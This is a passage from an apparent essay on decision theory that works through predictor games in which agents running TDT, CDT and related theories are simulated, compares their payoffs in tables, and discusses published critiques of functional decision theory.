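Moving from TDT1 to TDT2 makes Bob richer and nobody poorer, which the commenter took as a sign of a serious deficiency in TDT1. The short statements of TDT don't seem to rule out TDT2, but they don't specify how to build it either. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which differences the agent should use.

### Agents that cooperate only with their clones

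Before Alice and Bob came up, a commenter had warned that if variants of TDT can prove their choices aren't linked, they will stop cooperating with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The result could be a population of CliqueBots, programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the CliqueBot's rule as "cooperate if the other program is equal to this program, else defect". Players in this game submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program can read the other's code. Two CliqueBots are a cooperative equilibrium because they cooperate and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. With the payoffs above, a player who switches meets a CliqueBot that defects, and gets at most $1 instead of $3.

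This cooperation is fragile. If someone adds a comment to one of two CliqueBots, they defect against each other and get $1 each, although the comment doesn't change how either one works. A theory meant to help agents cooperate with others who reason alike would do badly if it failed whenever two programmers formatted their code differently.

The Alice and Bob example is a good answer to the claim that separation must lead to this, because the same two programs separate in Problem 1 and cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is less convincing as a general solution, because it relies on both programs describing their situation in the same words, which is easy when they differ by one comment. Two programs written by different people might describe each other in ways that don't match, and then neither could show that they had the same input. The commenter who proposed the example said only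 that "hopefully" the algorithm would compress the information in the right way.

Separation also doesn't solve the original problem for the program that the predictor simulates. Bob avoids the problem because he isn't Alice, but Alice still gets $1,000 less than a CDT player. If Alice's programmer adds a new comment, the predictor can simulate the new version. The commenter who warned about CliqueBots also argued that every exact version of TDT has a matching game in which it does worse than both CDT and the other versions of TDT that can distinguish themselves from it.

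Other theories that one-box in Newcomb's problem have the same weakness. If the predictor always simulates an EDT agent, an EDT player treats its own choice as strong evidence of what the simulated agent did, and one-boxes. A TDT player can work this out and take both boxes. The table shows what each player gets when the predictor announces which theory it simulated, assuming that every agent can predict the choices of agents running other theories:

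| Simulated agent | CDT player | EDT player | TDT player |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| EDT | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| CDT | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

CDT never comes last in this table, but it is the worst theory for the predictor to simulate. A simulated CDT agent takes both boxes, so Box B is empty and every player gets $1,000, whatever its theory.

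## A coin decides whether a CDT or a TDT agent is simulated

A defender of TDT can complain that the rules of Problem 1 mention only one theory. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* replied with a version that mentions two and treats them alike. The predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor simulates a CDT agent facing this game, and if it lands tails, a TDT agent. It fills Box B by the usual rule and tells the player everything except how the coin landed. The line of pseudocode that draws a program becomes

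```
sim = CDT if coin() == "heads" else TDT
```

For a TDT player, the linked share is 0.5, 500 times the break-even point, so the player one-boxes, and so does the simulated TDT agent. CDT agents, whether simulated or not, take both boxes as long as they don't suspect they are the simulation.

| Coin | Box B | TDT player gets | CDT player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (CDT simulated) | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
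| Tails (TDT simulated) | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Average | | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The CDT player gets $1,000 more than the TDT player whichever way the coin lands. A TDT player can't earn more by copying CDT, because the simulated TDT agent would copy CDT too. Box B would then be empty after tails as well as heads, and both players would get $1,000.

Some of the comments from 2012 give slightly different figures. The commenter who described the coin game gave the CDT player $500,500, which results from counting Box A only when Box B is full. A comment elsewhere on the forum gave $500,500 to the TDT player instead, as if that player collected $1,000 after heads from a box it didn't take. Each error halves the gap, but the CDT player still wins more. $500,500 is actually the average winnings of a crowd in which half the players run each theory.

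Because the coin is fair, swapping the two names in the pseudocode would not change anyone's winnings. CDT's lead therefore comes from what the two simulated agents choose, not from the rules singling out TDT by name. Both kinds of player find Box B full if the TDT agent was simulated and empty if the CDT agent was, but only the CDT player also takes Box A.

### Uneven odds

Suppose that the predictor uses a biased coin, so that it simulates a TDT agent with probability *t* and a CDT agent otherwise. The linked share for a TDT player is then *t*. If *t* is above *a*/*b*, the TDT player one-boxes and expects *tb*, while the CDT player expects *a* + *tb*. If *t* is below *a*/*b*, agents of both kinds take both boxes, Box B is always empty, and everyone gets *a*. With the usual sums, the results are:

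| *t* | TDT player's choice | TDT player expects | CDT player expects | CDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.0005 | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.1 | Box B only | $100,000 | $101,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | Box B only | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | Box B only | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the second row, a TDT player would expect only $500 from one-boxing, so it takes both boxes for a certain $1,000. As *t* passes 0.001, the TDT player's expectation rises smoothly from $1,000, but the CDT player's jumps from $1,000 to $2,000. Below that threshold, the simulated TDT agent takes both boxes, so CDT players gain nothing from it.

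Just above the threshold, the TDT player gives up a certain $1,000 for about a 0.1 percent chance of $1 million. The calculation treats every dollar as equally valuable. Someone who values each extra dollar less as they get richer would want better odds. If value grows with the square root of the sum, for example, the threshold rises from 0.1 percent to about 3.2 percent.

More money in Box A widens the gap, as it does in Problem 1, but only while *a* is less than *tb*. CDT's expected winnings can therefore approach twice TDT's but never reach it. With a fair coin and $499,999 in Box A, the TDT player expects $500,000 and the CDT player $999,999. If Box A held $500,001 instead, the TDT agents would also take both boxes, and everyone would get $500,001.

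Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, derived a condition that gives the same gap. He used a model of Newcomb's problem in which an agent's theory may influence the prediction, and compared the average winnings if each theory were imposed on everyone. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT, instead of a theory that one-boxes, raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. CDT's lead is *a* − Δ*b*, where *a* is the small sum and *b* is the large one, so CDT earns more when Δ is less than *a*/*b*. If the coin's odds are fixed in advance, the player's theory has no influence on what the predictor simulates, so Δ is zero and CDT leads by the whole of Box A.

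### A table for two codes

The coin game can also be a game between two programs, X and Y, that the predictor simulates with equal probability. Each program makes one choice, which it gives both when the predictor simulates it and when it is the player. Here are its average winnings as the player:

| | Y one-boxes | Y two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| X one-boxes | X $1,000,000, Y $1,000,000 | X $500,000, Y $501,000 |
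| X two-boxes | X $501,000, Y $500,000 | X $1,000, Y $1,000 |

X earns $499,000 more by one-boxing than by two-boxing, whether Y one-boxes or two-boxes. A programmer who wants X to earn as much as possible should therefore make it one-box. As in Newcomb's problem, even a programmer who accepts CDT should do this if the predictor hasn't run the simulation yet.

Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the choice that gives each program a higher payoff also gives the best result for X and Y together.

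A conflict appears only if we compare the two programs' earnings. If one program one-boxes and the other two-boxes, the two-boxer earns $1,000 more, and if they make the same choice, they tie. So if the programmer cares only about X's lead over Y, two-boxing improves X's position by $1,000 whatever Y does.

One commenter in the thread described this distinction as the difference between "winning as much as possible" and "winning the most out of all possible agents". TDT aims for the first. To make sure it never finished behind a CDT agent, a TDT agent would have to take both boxes in the coin game. That would cost it $499,000 on average, and its only gain would be that the CDT agent lost $500,000.

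### Is CDT exploiting TDT or making a mistake?

The commenter who described the coin game thought that CDT "takes advantage of TDT's prudence" and that TDT does worse because CDT lacks that prudence. On this view, "the best I can do is not necessarily the best anyone can do".

Another commenter disagreed. The game isn't zero-sum, they argued, so CDT doesn't really outperform TDT. It makes a stupid mistake and pays less for it than TDT does. (This reply puts the two-boxer $5,000 ahead, where the correct figure is $1,000.)

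We can use the table to calculate how much CDT's choice costs each type of player. Let X run TDT and Y run CDT. If both programs one-boxed, each would get $1,000,000. Because Y takes both boxes, X gets $500,000 and Y gets $501,000. By this measure, CDT's choice costs TDT players $500,000 and CDT players $499,000, because CDT players also collect $1,000 from Box A.

A CDT player would dispute the $499,000 loss, because that figure assumes that the simulated agent would also have chosen differently. The player believes that leaving Box A behind would only lower its average from $501,000 to $500,000.

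Saying that CDT players take advantage of TDT players' prudence is also a little misleading. A CDT player takes both boxes at every value of *t*, including zero, when there is no prudence to exploit. Its choice also takes nothing from TDT players, who lose money because the predictor sometimes simulates a CDT agent. They would lose the same amount if no CDT agent ever played.

The second commenter better explains which code to write. But as in Newcomb's problem, that doesn't settle what an agent should do once the predictor has filled the boxes.

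### Drawing from a population

So far, the odds of simulating a TDT agent have not depended on how well each theory does. Suppose instead that the predictor draws the simulated agent from the current population of players, so that *t* is both the TDT share of the population and the probability that the predictor simulates a TDT agent. After each round, the players leave successors in proportion to their winnings, and each successor runs its parent's theory.

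While *t* is above 0.001, TDT players average *tb* and CDT players average *a* + *tb*. The average over the whole population is

*tb* + (1 − *t*)*a*,

and the TDT share in the next round is

*t* × *tb* / (*tb* + (1 − *t*)*a*).

The fraction after the multiplication sign is below one whenever there are any CDT players, so the TDT share falls. Starting from an even split, the first round takes it from 50 percent to about 49.95 percent. Here is what happens after that, with the number of rounds rounded to the nearest ten:

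| Rounds | TDT share | TDT players average | CDT players average | Everyone averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 410 | 25% | $250,000 | $251,000 | $250,750 |
| 590 | 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| 690 | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 | $10,990 |
| 700 | Just under 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

While TDT agents take one box, CDT agents win $1,000 more than they do, and this lead matters more as the TDT share falls and everyone wins less. It is 0.2 percent of a TDT agent's winnings at the start and 10 percent when the TDT share is down to 1 percent. Just before the share reaches 0.1 percent, agents still win about $2,000 on average. Below 0.1 percent, the remaining TDT agents take both boxes, so the average drops to $1,000 and neither theory grows faster than the other.

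The CDT players' success therefore removes the source of most of their income, which falls from $501,000 each to $1,000. No individual CDT player has a reason to stop this by one-boxing, because its choice doesn't change which program the predictor has already run for it.

Even if only one player in a thousand runs CDT at the start and the rest run TDT, the same decline happens in about 6,900 rounds. TDT agents can't take over a CDT population in the same way. While they are fewer than one in a thousand, they take both boxes and earn the same as everyone else. If chance pushes them above that share, they start one-boxing and earn less than the CDT agents.

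### What the decline depends on

This result needs a large population and a separate draw for each player, so that each group's winnings stay close to their average. If the predictor made a single draw for everyone, then the first time it drew a CDT agent, every TDT player would win nothing and leave no successors, and TDT would disappear in that round.

The model also assumes that all TDT agents run the same code, that everyone knows the current share, and that each agent cares only about its own winnings in the present round. An agent that cared about its theory's future share of the population might act differently. If the TDT agents took both boxes from the start, they would keep their half of the population indefinitely, but everyone would get $1,000 a round. The TDT agents in the model aren't trying to keep their share, so it would be unfair to criticise them for losing it.

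Whether the TDT agents should regret their decline also depends on how much the population can grow. Suppose every $1,000 pays for one successor and the population can grow without limit. In the first round, one-boxing gives each TDT agent an average of 500 successors, compared with one if TDT agents take both boxes. One-boxing continues to produce more successors until their share of the population falls to 0.1 percent. The TDT agents therefore end up as a tiny part of the population, but far more numerous than if they had taken both boxes throughout. If the population has a fixed size, their numbers fall along with their share.

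In another evolutionary model, the advantage is reversed. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated 10,000 agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. Some agents used functional decision theory (FDT), TDT's successor. Others always defected, as CDT agents do in this game, and the rest always cooperated. Two cooperators got 7 points each, and two defectors got 4 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1.

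Before choosing, each agent received a signal that identified its opponent's type correctly 90 percent of the time. The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. With equal numbers of each type, Topper calculated average scores of 6.8 for FDT, 6.1 for CDT and 3.1 for the unconditional cooperators. FDT came to dominate the population. When Topper lowered the signal's accuracy to 60 percent or less, the FDT agents always defected and did no better or worse than the CDT agents. At about 65 percent, they began to win again.

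Topper also gave CDT a large majority at the start, and FDT still took over as long as occasional mutations changed agents from one type to another. In that environment, CDT can be invaded and FDT can't, which is the reverse of what happens when the predictor draws from the population.

An FDT agent in Topper's game can usually withhold cooperation from a CDT agent, but a simulated TDT agent cannot. When it one-boxes, the predictor fills Box B for the next player, whichever decision theory that player follows.

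A three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma falls between these cases. Each player either keeps 2 points or gives 3 points to each of the other two, and everyone can read everyone else's code. Two TDT agents who meet one CDT agent do better by giving, because each then gets 3 points from the other instead of keeping 2. But the CDT agent gets 8 points, 3 from each of them plus the 2 it kept. A TDT agent who meets two CDT agents keeps its 2 points. Three TDT agents all give and get 6 points each.

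If players meet at random and a fraction *t* of them are TDT agents, a TDT agent's average score minus a CDT agent's is 2*t*(1 − 2*t*). TDT agents do better when they are the minority and worse when they are the majority, so the population settles at an even split. TDT agents can refuse to help when they are outnumbered, but they can't shut out a single CDT agent without also giving up what they gain from each other.

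In the box game, TDT could recover if the predictor were more likely to simulate the player's own program. If it simulates the player's code with probability *e* and otherwise draws from the population, TDT's lead is *eb* − *a*, as it was for the weaker predictor in Newcomb's problem, and doesn't depend on *t*. If *e* is 0.002, TDT players earn $1,000 more than CDT players, so they gradually take over and average winnings rise towards $1,000,000. If *e* is 0.0005, TDT players earn $500 less and still decline, at about half the original speed.

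Brian Skyrms studied this kind of correlation in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994). He argued that the right framework for evolution with correlated encounters is the one in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the standard statement of evidential decision theory. This framework fits the box game because a type's growth depends on its members' average payoff, whether or not their choices caused that payoff. When *e* is zero, players of both types find Box B full equally often, so even an evidential comparison favours the players who also take Box A.

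## The predictor draws from thousands of slightly different programs

In the coin game, every TDT agent ran the same code. Real programs are rarely identical, and a distribution over full source codes lists two programs separately even if they differ only in one comment. Suppose the predictor simulates a CDT agent 10 percent of the time and spreads the other 90 percent evenly over 10,000 variants of TDT. The player knows this distribution but doesn't know which program the predictor drew.

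The predictor draws each variant with probability 0.00009. If a TDT player is linked only to exact copies of itself, *L* is also 0.00009. That is less than a tenth of the break-even point, so the player takes both boxes. The other 9,999 variants reason the same way. Box B is always empty, and everyone gets $1,000.

If the player is linked to all 10,000 variants, *L* is 0.9. Every variant one-boxes, TDT players average $900,000 and CDT players average $901,000.

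Both calculations use the same programs, announcement and money. They differ only in what counts as running the same computation, and that difference is worth $899,000 to a TDT player and $900,000 to a CDT player.

If only exact copies are linked, the result also depends on how finely the programmers have divided the family:

| TDT variants | *L* | TDT player's choice | TDT player expects | CDT player expects |
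|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Box B only | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 100 | 0.009 | Box B only | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 899 | 0.001001 | Box B only | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 901 | 0.000999 | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.00009 | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The switch comes at 900 variants, where 0.9 divided by the number of variants equals *a*/*b*. Adding two programs to a family of 899 leaves everybody much worse off, even if the new programs differ from the others only in a comment and the family's total weight stays at 90 percent. It is hard to accept that rational choice depends on such a change.

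### Ninety dollars for everyone

When one variant one-boxes, it raises the chance that Box B is full by 0.00009. This adds $90 to every variant's expected winnings, including its own, but the variant gives up the $1,000 in Box A. If all 10,000 variants one-box, each expects $900,000. If one of them switches to taking both boxes while the rest keep one-boxing, it expects $900,910.

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with 10,000 players, unlike the coin game with its two programs. A commenter on drnickbone's random-draw game noticed the difference in 2012, writing that if the space of possible agents is large enough, each individual version of TDT does best by two-boxing, and TDT's advantage is that it can raise the winnings of a whole range of agents at once.

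Another commenter thought that a TDT agent should one-box as long as there was any chance that it was the simulated agent. With exact-copy linking, this is too strong, since a 0.00009 chance is worth only $90. But one-boxing becomes the better choice if the player is linked to just eleven other variants, which raises *L* to 12 × 0.00009, or 0.00108. If the 10,000 variants fall into clusters of at least twelve, all of them one-box and each has an expected payoff of $900,000, the same as if the whole family were linked.

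Uncertainty also favours one-boxing here. Let *c* be the player's probability that the whole family is linked, with exact copies as the only alternative. Then

*L* = 0.00009 + 0.89991*c*,

which passes the threshold once *c* is above about 0.001. So a TDT player who is almost sure that the other variants aren't linked to it should still leave Box A behind. With $500,000 in Box A, it would need *c* to be above about 0.56, and the question of which programs are linked becomes much harder to avoid.

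### Sneaky strategies

drnickbone's 2012 follow-up post, *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, discusses ways TDT and similar agents might beat these games. The ideas from the surrounding discussion all exploit differences between the variants, and how well they work depends on what the predictor reveals.

The simplest way for a player to tell whether it is running the simulated program is to compare its own code with that program's, as Bob did with Alice's. A commenter suggested a coarser version, which divides TDT agents into two groups, TDT-A and TDT-B, by adding a random bit to each program's source code in advance. If the predictor reveals the simulated program's bit, players with the other bit know that they aren't running the simulated program and can take both boxes.

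The predictor draws the simulated agent from 10,000 variants. This agent hears the same disclosure as the player, so a simulated TDT agent always finds a match and one-boxes.

| What the predictor reveals about the draw | TDT player expects | CDT player expects | CDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full source code | $900,999.91 | $901,000 | $0.09 |
| The theory and the bit | $900,550 | $901,000 | $450 |
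| The theory only | $900,100 | $901,000 | $900 |
| Nothing beyond the distribution | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |

In the first row, the TDT player falls behind only when the predictor draws the player's exact code, which happens about once in 11,000 games and costs the player $1,000. In the third row, the player can at least take both boxes when it hears that the predictor simulated a CDT agent.

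The last row is drnickbone's actual game, where comparing codes doesn't help any program on the list. Variant 7, for example, can find its own code among the 10,000, but it has nothing to compare that code with. A program that isn't on the list is better off because it can see that the predictor never simulates it. It can take both boxes and expect $901,000, provided the listed variants don't copy its choice.

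Acting on a bit that the predictor doesn't reveal makes every variant worse off. If the variants agreed that those with a 0 would one-box and those with a 1 would take both boxes, Box B would be full only 45 percent of the time. The first group would expect $450,000 and the second $451,000, the same as a CDT player. Everyone would expect about $450,000 less than if all the variants one-boxed.

The remaining idea, which TDT and TDT-prime could use in Problem 1, is for the shared part of each program to output a strategy that the program then applies to its own code. When the predictor reveals only the distribution, no shared strategy lets TDT match CDT's winnings without making everyone poorer. If a fraction *k* of the variants one-box, the average TDT player expects $1,000 + *k* × $899,000, so the best shared strategy on average is for every variant to one-box, which still leaves TDT $1,000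 behind CDT. But choosing a strategy can keep the variants out of the exact-copy trap, because the step that selects the strategy links them even if their code comments differ.

This works only if each variant chooses the strategy without favouring itself. Variant 7 would get $910 more under a rule that lets it take both boxes and makes every other variant take only one. Variant 8 would prefer a rule that exempts variant 8 instead. If each variant follows its own favourite rule, they all take both boxes and get $1,000 each.

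### Identity by origin

Updateless decision theory (UDT) already has agents choose a policy as if they had observed nothing. To work out what its policy affects, a standard UDT agent looks for its own source code in its description of the world, using quining, a technique that lets a program refer to its own code. In *Identity and quining in UDT*, Vanessa Kosoy (2015) argued that this gives the agent too little information about what it is. Her reasoning was that a programmer who builds a robot knows where the robot's program is running, so there is no reason to let the program think it might be something else with the same code.

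Kosoy's example is Problem 1 with a UDT agent in place of the TDT agent, and the UDT agent does worse than a CDT agent in the same way. To fix this, she proposes that an agent identify itself by the program or programmer that produced it, which she calls its precursor. The agent works out what the payoff would be if its precursor had produced a program with each possible policy, and then follows the best policy.

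The predictor's simulation of a UDT agent doesn't depend on what the precursor builds, so the new kind of agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If the predictor instead simulates whatever the precursor built, the agent one-boxes, as in Newcomb's problem.

But if the predictor always simulates Kosoy's new kind of agent, whoever the player is, that agent takes both boxes, Box B is empty, and the player gets $1,000. Kosoy accepts this. The precursor can't change what the simulated agent does, so it couldn't have earned more by building anything else.

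A commenter objected that the agent could one-box and get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Kosoy replied that the correct decision algorithm is the one that a rational precursor would build. The simulated agent's two-boxing is a fixed fact about the world under Kosoy's standard, but part of what the agent is deciding under the commenter's.

Suppose that each of the 10,000 TDT variants is replaced by a program that follows Kosoy's rule, and that the predictor compiled its list without looking at what this player's precursor produced. Every program then takes both boxes, so Box B is empty and everyone gets only $1,000, which means CDT never comes out ahead. Comments no longer matter, and neither does the number of variants, since the same thing happens with a list of one.

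When the agent imagines what its precursor might have built, it may consider a program that reasons just as it does. The simulated agent reasons that way too, so the link that Kosoy wanted to remove can return. She proposed that the agent instead imagine a lookup table, which stores an answer for every input and does no reasoning. Another commenter pointed out that an agent with more computing power than its precursor could work out what the precursor really produced, and would then have to reason from assumptions it knew to be false. Kosoy suggested limiting this part of the calculation to the precursor's computing power.

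Someone also worried that agents defined by origin would stop cooperating with their copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kosoy answered that they would still cooperate if their precursors were in symmetrical positions, because what one precursor produces then determines what the other produces. This seems right for two copies of one program in a laboratory, but it applies less well to programs written by unrelated programmers, who may have arrived at similar code by different routes.

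### Scots and English

So far the predictor has run programs, but it could also forecast a player's choice from what similar people do. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and that the predictor goes by nationality. It runs nothing like the player's algorithm and may know nothing else about the player. MacAskill argues that, on the most natural reading, FDT treats the link between the choice and the prediction as a mere statistical correlation and recommends taking both boxes. He thinks most realistic predictors would work in a similar way, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

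To put numbers on this, suppose that 90 percent of Scots one-box, that 90 percent of the English two-box, and that the predictor fills Box B for every Scot and for nobody else. With 1,000 players from each country, the results are:

| | One-boxers | Each gets | Two-boxers | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scots | 900 | $1,000,000 | 100 | $1,001,000 |
| English | 100 | $0 | 900 | $1,000 |
| Average | | $900,000 | | $101,000 |

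One-boxers are $799,000 richer on average, and the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. Yet a Scot who knows how the predictor works can infer that Box B is full and that taking Box A as well adds $1,000. Even an EDT player would take both boxes, because someone who knows their nationality learns nothing more about Box B from their choice.

MacAskill says that you can create a Newcomb problem whenever the predictor does better than chance. This example isn't a Newcomb problem for a player who knows the rule, so two-boxing doesn't look like a failure of FDT. His objection has more force when the player has no idea which features the predictor uses. He also reports a suggestion from Abram Demski, another writer on decision theory, that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing in such cases. MacAskill answers that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing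 never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation.

Some defenders replied that the Scots' habit must have a cause, which might connect their choices to the player's. One example was a fairy tale that 10 percent of Scots read. Suppose the predictor simulates a randomly drawn Scot and fills Box B accordingly. If the player and everyone else who read the tale reason the same way about the boxes, *L* is 0.1 and a TDT player should one-box. If the player's choice is linked to nobody else's, the player's one-in-five-million chance of being drawn adds 20 cents to the expected value of one-boxing.

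*L* differs from the share of Scots who one-box, because 90% of them might do so for reasons unrelated to the player's. The predictor would then fill Box B most of the time, but this would give the player no reason to leave Box A behind.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a more recent defence on the AI Alignment Forum, reaches the same verdict about nationality. If the predictor looks only at nationality, a Scot who keeps one-boxing is mistaken, and Scots who realise this will take both boxes and get the best result. But this works only while the predictor relies on the Scots' old reputation for one-boxing. If it simulates a newly drawn Scot each time, Scots who reason this way and take both boxes will leave Box B empty for one another, as the 10,000 variants do under exact-copy linking.

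### Where does the verdict jump?

MacAskill next objects that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. He imagines a physical process S, something like a brain lesion, that makes people one-box and also causes money to be in Box B. Here FDT recommends taking both boxes. If another agent instead looks at S, sees that it will make the player one-box, and puts the money in, FDT's followers will presumably want to one-box, although S still determines everything. MacAskill then asks what happens if this agent barely understands what it is doing. He also imagines a series of cases in which S itself gradually becomes more complicated and more like a predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one.

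A sudden change of recommendation isn't a problem in itself. Any theory that compares expected winnings will switch at the point where the two choices are equally good, and a player who chooses wrongly near that point loses almost nothing. If *L* rises gradually along MacAskill's series, one-boxing starts out $1,000 worse than two-boxing, becomes equally good when *L* reaches 0.001, and then gradually becomes better.

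The objection is much stronger if a link must be either complete or absent. *L* then jumps from 0 to 1 when somebody adds the last component to S, and the value of one-boxing relative to two-boxing jumps from −$1,000 to $999,000. A defender of TDT must therefore argue either that links come in degrees or that the player is unsure whether there is a link. The second option assumes that there is a fact about whether the link exists.

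*Pragmatic FDT* accepts the jumps and even adds some. It proposes a version of the theory called p-FDT, which looks for a relationship between the player's decision process and something else in the world that the player can identify and profit from. It behaves like CDT when it finds none. As the predictor becomes more capable, the recommendation changes as follows:

- Against a predictor that uses only nationality, take both boxes.
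- Against a shrewd human judge of character, usually take both boxes, and expect the judge to foresee it.
- Against a predictor that simulates the player, take one box.
- If the player can reliably detect whether it is in the simulation, one-box inside it and take both boxes outside.

The second recommendation seems hasty. The post grants that the player's decision process is really connected to the judge's forecast. As with the weaker predictor in Newcomb's problem, a very slight connection is enough to favour one-boxing at the usual sums, so a defender of p-FDT would need to show that almost nothing the player controls affects the judge's forecast.

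### Which programs are the same?

MacAskill also denies that there is any objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in the foreign country, the two calculators compute different things, but if it means "positive" there, they compute the same thing and write it differently. According to MacAskill, there are only two physical processes and a choice of how to interpret them. If he is right, FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of notation.

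*Pragmatic FDT* replies that the agent needs only a usable translation. Let *f* and *g* be the functions that two programs compute, and suppose that one rule, φ, translates the inputs of *f* into inputs of *g*, and another, ψ, translates the outputs. The programs are equivalent for the agent's purposes if

*g*(φ(*x*)) = ψ(*f*(*x*))

for the inputs that matter. For the calculators, φ changes nothing and ψ adds or removes the minus sign. The translation can ignore irrelevant details, such as whether the user is standing on their head, and it doesn't have to cover every input.

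Notation causes even less trouble in the box game, because the predictor has to decide which answers to treat as one-boxing before it can fill Box B, and everyone plays under that rule. A simulated program that reverses the player's answers is easy to translate, but it still counts against one-boxing.

MacAskill anticipates an appeal to theories of computation, but thinks it would match the player's algorithm to too many things, because on most such theories one physical process runs many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might run the player's algorithm, and then supposing that the player chose differently would mean supposing that the economy was different too. *Pragmatic FDT* answers that a translation between two processes must be one that the agent can understand and gain from, and that nobody has proposed a plausible one between a brain and the US economy.

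This answer is reasonable if the 10,000 variants differ only in their comments. Any competent variant can find a translation to the others, or at least to eleven of them, and one-box. For programs with less in common, *L* under this answer depends on how good the player is at finding translations. The post accepts that different agents may rightly decide differently for this reason. *Random thoughts on game theory*, by a writer sympathetic to TDT, says that games with many copies of oneself are fairly easy, but concedes that with anything short of a precise copy "everything gets a lot more confusing".

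In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that an FDT agent must consider what would happen if FDT recommended a certain act, which would change the choice of every FDT agent in history who faced the same problem. He gives the example of someone who knows that having a child will make their life miserable, and who believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, this person would probably never have been born. They would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having the child.

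A commenter replied that the story fails if every father was in the same position, because some first ancestor had no such reason to have a child. Schwarz answered that he had meant the connection between father and child to be likely, not certain. He said he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better than CDT agents in that version.

Schwarz asks why FDT's followers don't suppose something more modest, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". In the game with 10,000 variants, if the player supposes that TDT as a whole recommends one-boxing, all the variants' choices change together and *L* is 0.9. If it supposes only that it is itself a one-boxer, nothing follows about the 9,999 programs with other names, and *L* is at most 0.00009.

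He also complains that FDT has no account of how to calculate probabilities under an impossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't really give, and they leave how to calculate the probabilities as an open problem. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so the supposition would imply both that Box B is full and that it is empty.

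If FDT actually gives different outputs for two different problems, P and P′, Schwarz asks whether an agent that supposes a different output for P may keep the output for P′ fixed. The same question applies to the variants. Variant 7's problem is what to do as variant 7, and variant 8's is what to do as variant 8. If these are the same problem, or if the answers must change together, the whole family is linked. Otherwise, only exact copies are linked.

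*Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a defender's response to that essay, suggests looking for the link in a part of the program. It describes a person as "a longer calculation than The Algorithm", where The Algorithm is what the predictor examined. For example, someone testing whether 1,331 is prime will at some point check whether 7 divides it, a step they would share with someone who had earlier run only that check.

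On this view, two variants are linked if the step that chooses between one box and two is the same in both and receives the same input, whatever the rest of their code does. Variants that differ only in their comments, or in whether they convert dollars into yen, are therefore linked. The view doesn't settle whether a variant that reads its own name before choosing is linked to the others, because someone still has to decide whether the name counts as part of the input.

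## The random draw happens to match the player's program

In the game with 10,000 variants, if the predictor reveals the full source code of the program it drew and simulated, that code will occasionally be the player's own.

Tapatakt, a LessWrong user, built two problems around this coincidence. *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, from April 2025, uses boxes, and a later version, *Lucky Omega Problem*, uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. There, a programmer has solved about three million decision problems for an alien named Omega, each time by submitting a program to play the game. The tired programmer then writes a general-purpose Agent that works out how to get its programmer the highest payoff. After that, the programmer only has to paste in the text of each new problem.

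In the newest problem, Omega draws a program at random from all programs up to a certain length. Omega tells the player, which is the program the programmer submitted, "yes" if its source code is identical to the drawn program's and "no" otherwise. It tells the drawn program "yes" whether or not the two match. Each program then cooperates or doesn't. Omega cuts off any program that runs too long and treats its answer as blank. Only the programmer gets paid.

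If cooperating means one-boxing, the payoffs come in the same order as in the box game, because the drawn program's choice decides whether Box B is full:

| Player | Drawn program | Programmer's payoff | In the box game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Doesn't | Nothing | $0 |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | Low | $1,000 |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | High | $1,000,000 |
| Doesn't | Cooperates | Highest | $1,001,000 |

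The programmer submits the Agent, and the Agent hears "yes". Should it cooperate?

Tapatakt found that the theories disagree. Under FDT, the Agent chooses the output of its decision function that would have the best results. That function certainly controls the drawn program and may also control the player. The Agent would prefer that the drawn program cooperate and the player not, but it cooperates because the drawn program's cooperation matters more. A CDT agent that is unsure which of the two programs it is also cooperates, because the drawn program always receives "yes" and the player almost never does.

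UDT gives the opposite answer in Tapatakt's account. An updateless agent acts as the best program in its place would, and the best program to submit is one that never cooperates, because the draw doesn't depend on what the programmer submits and not cooperating yields a higher payoff against any drawn program.

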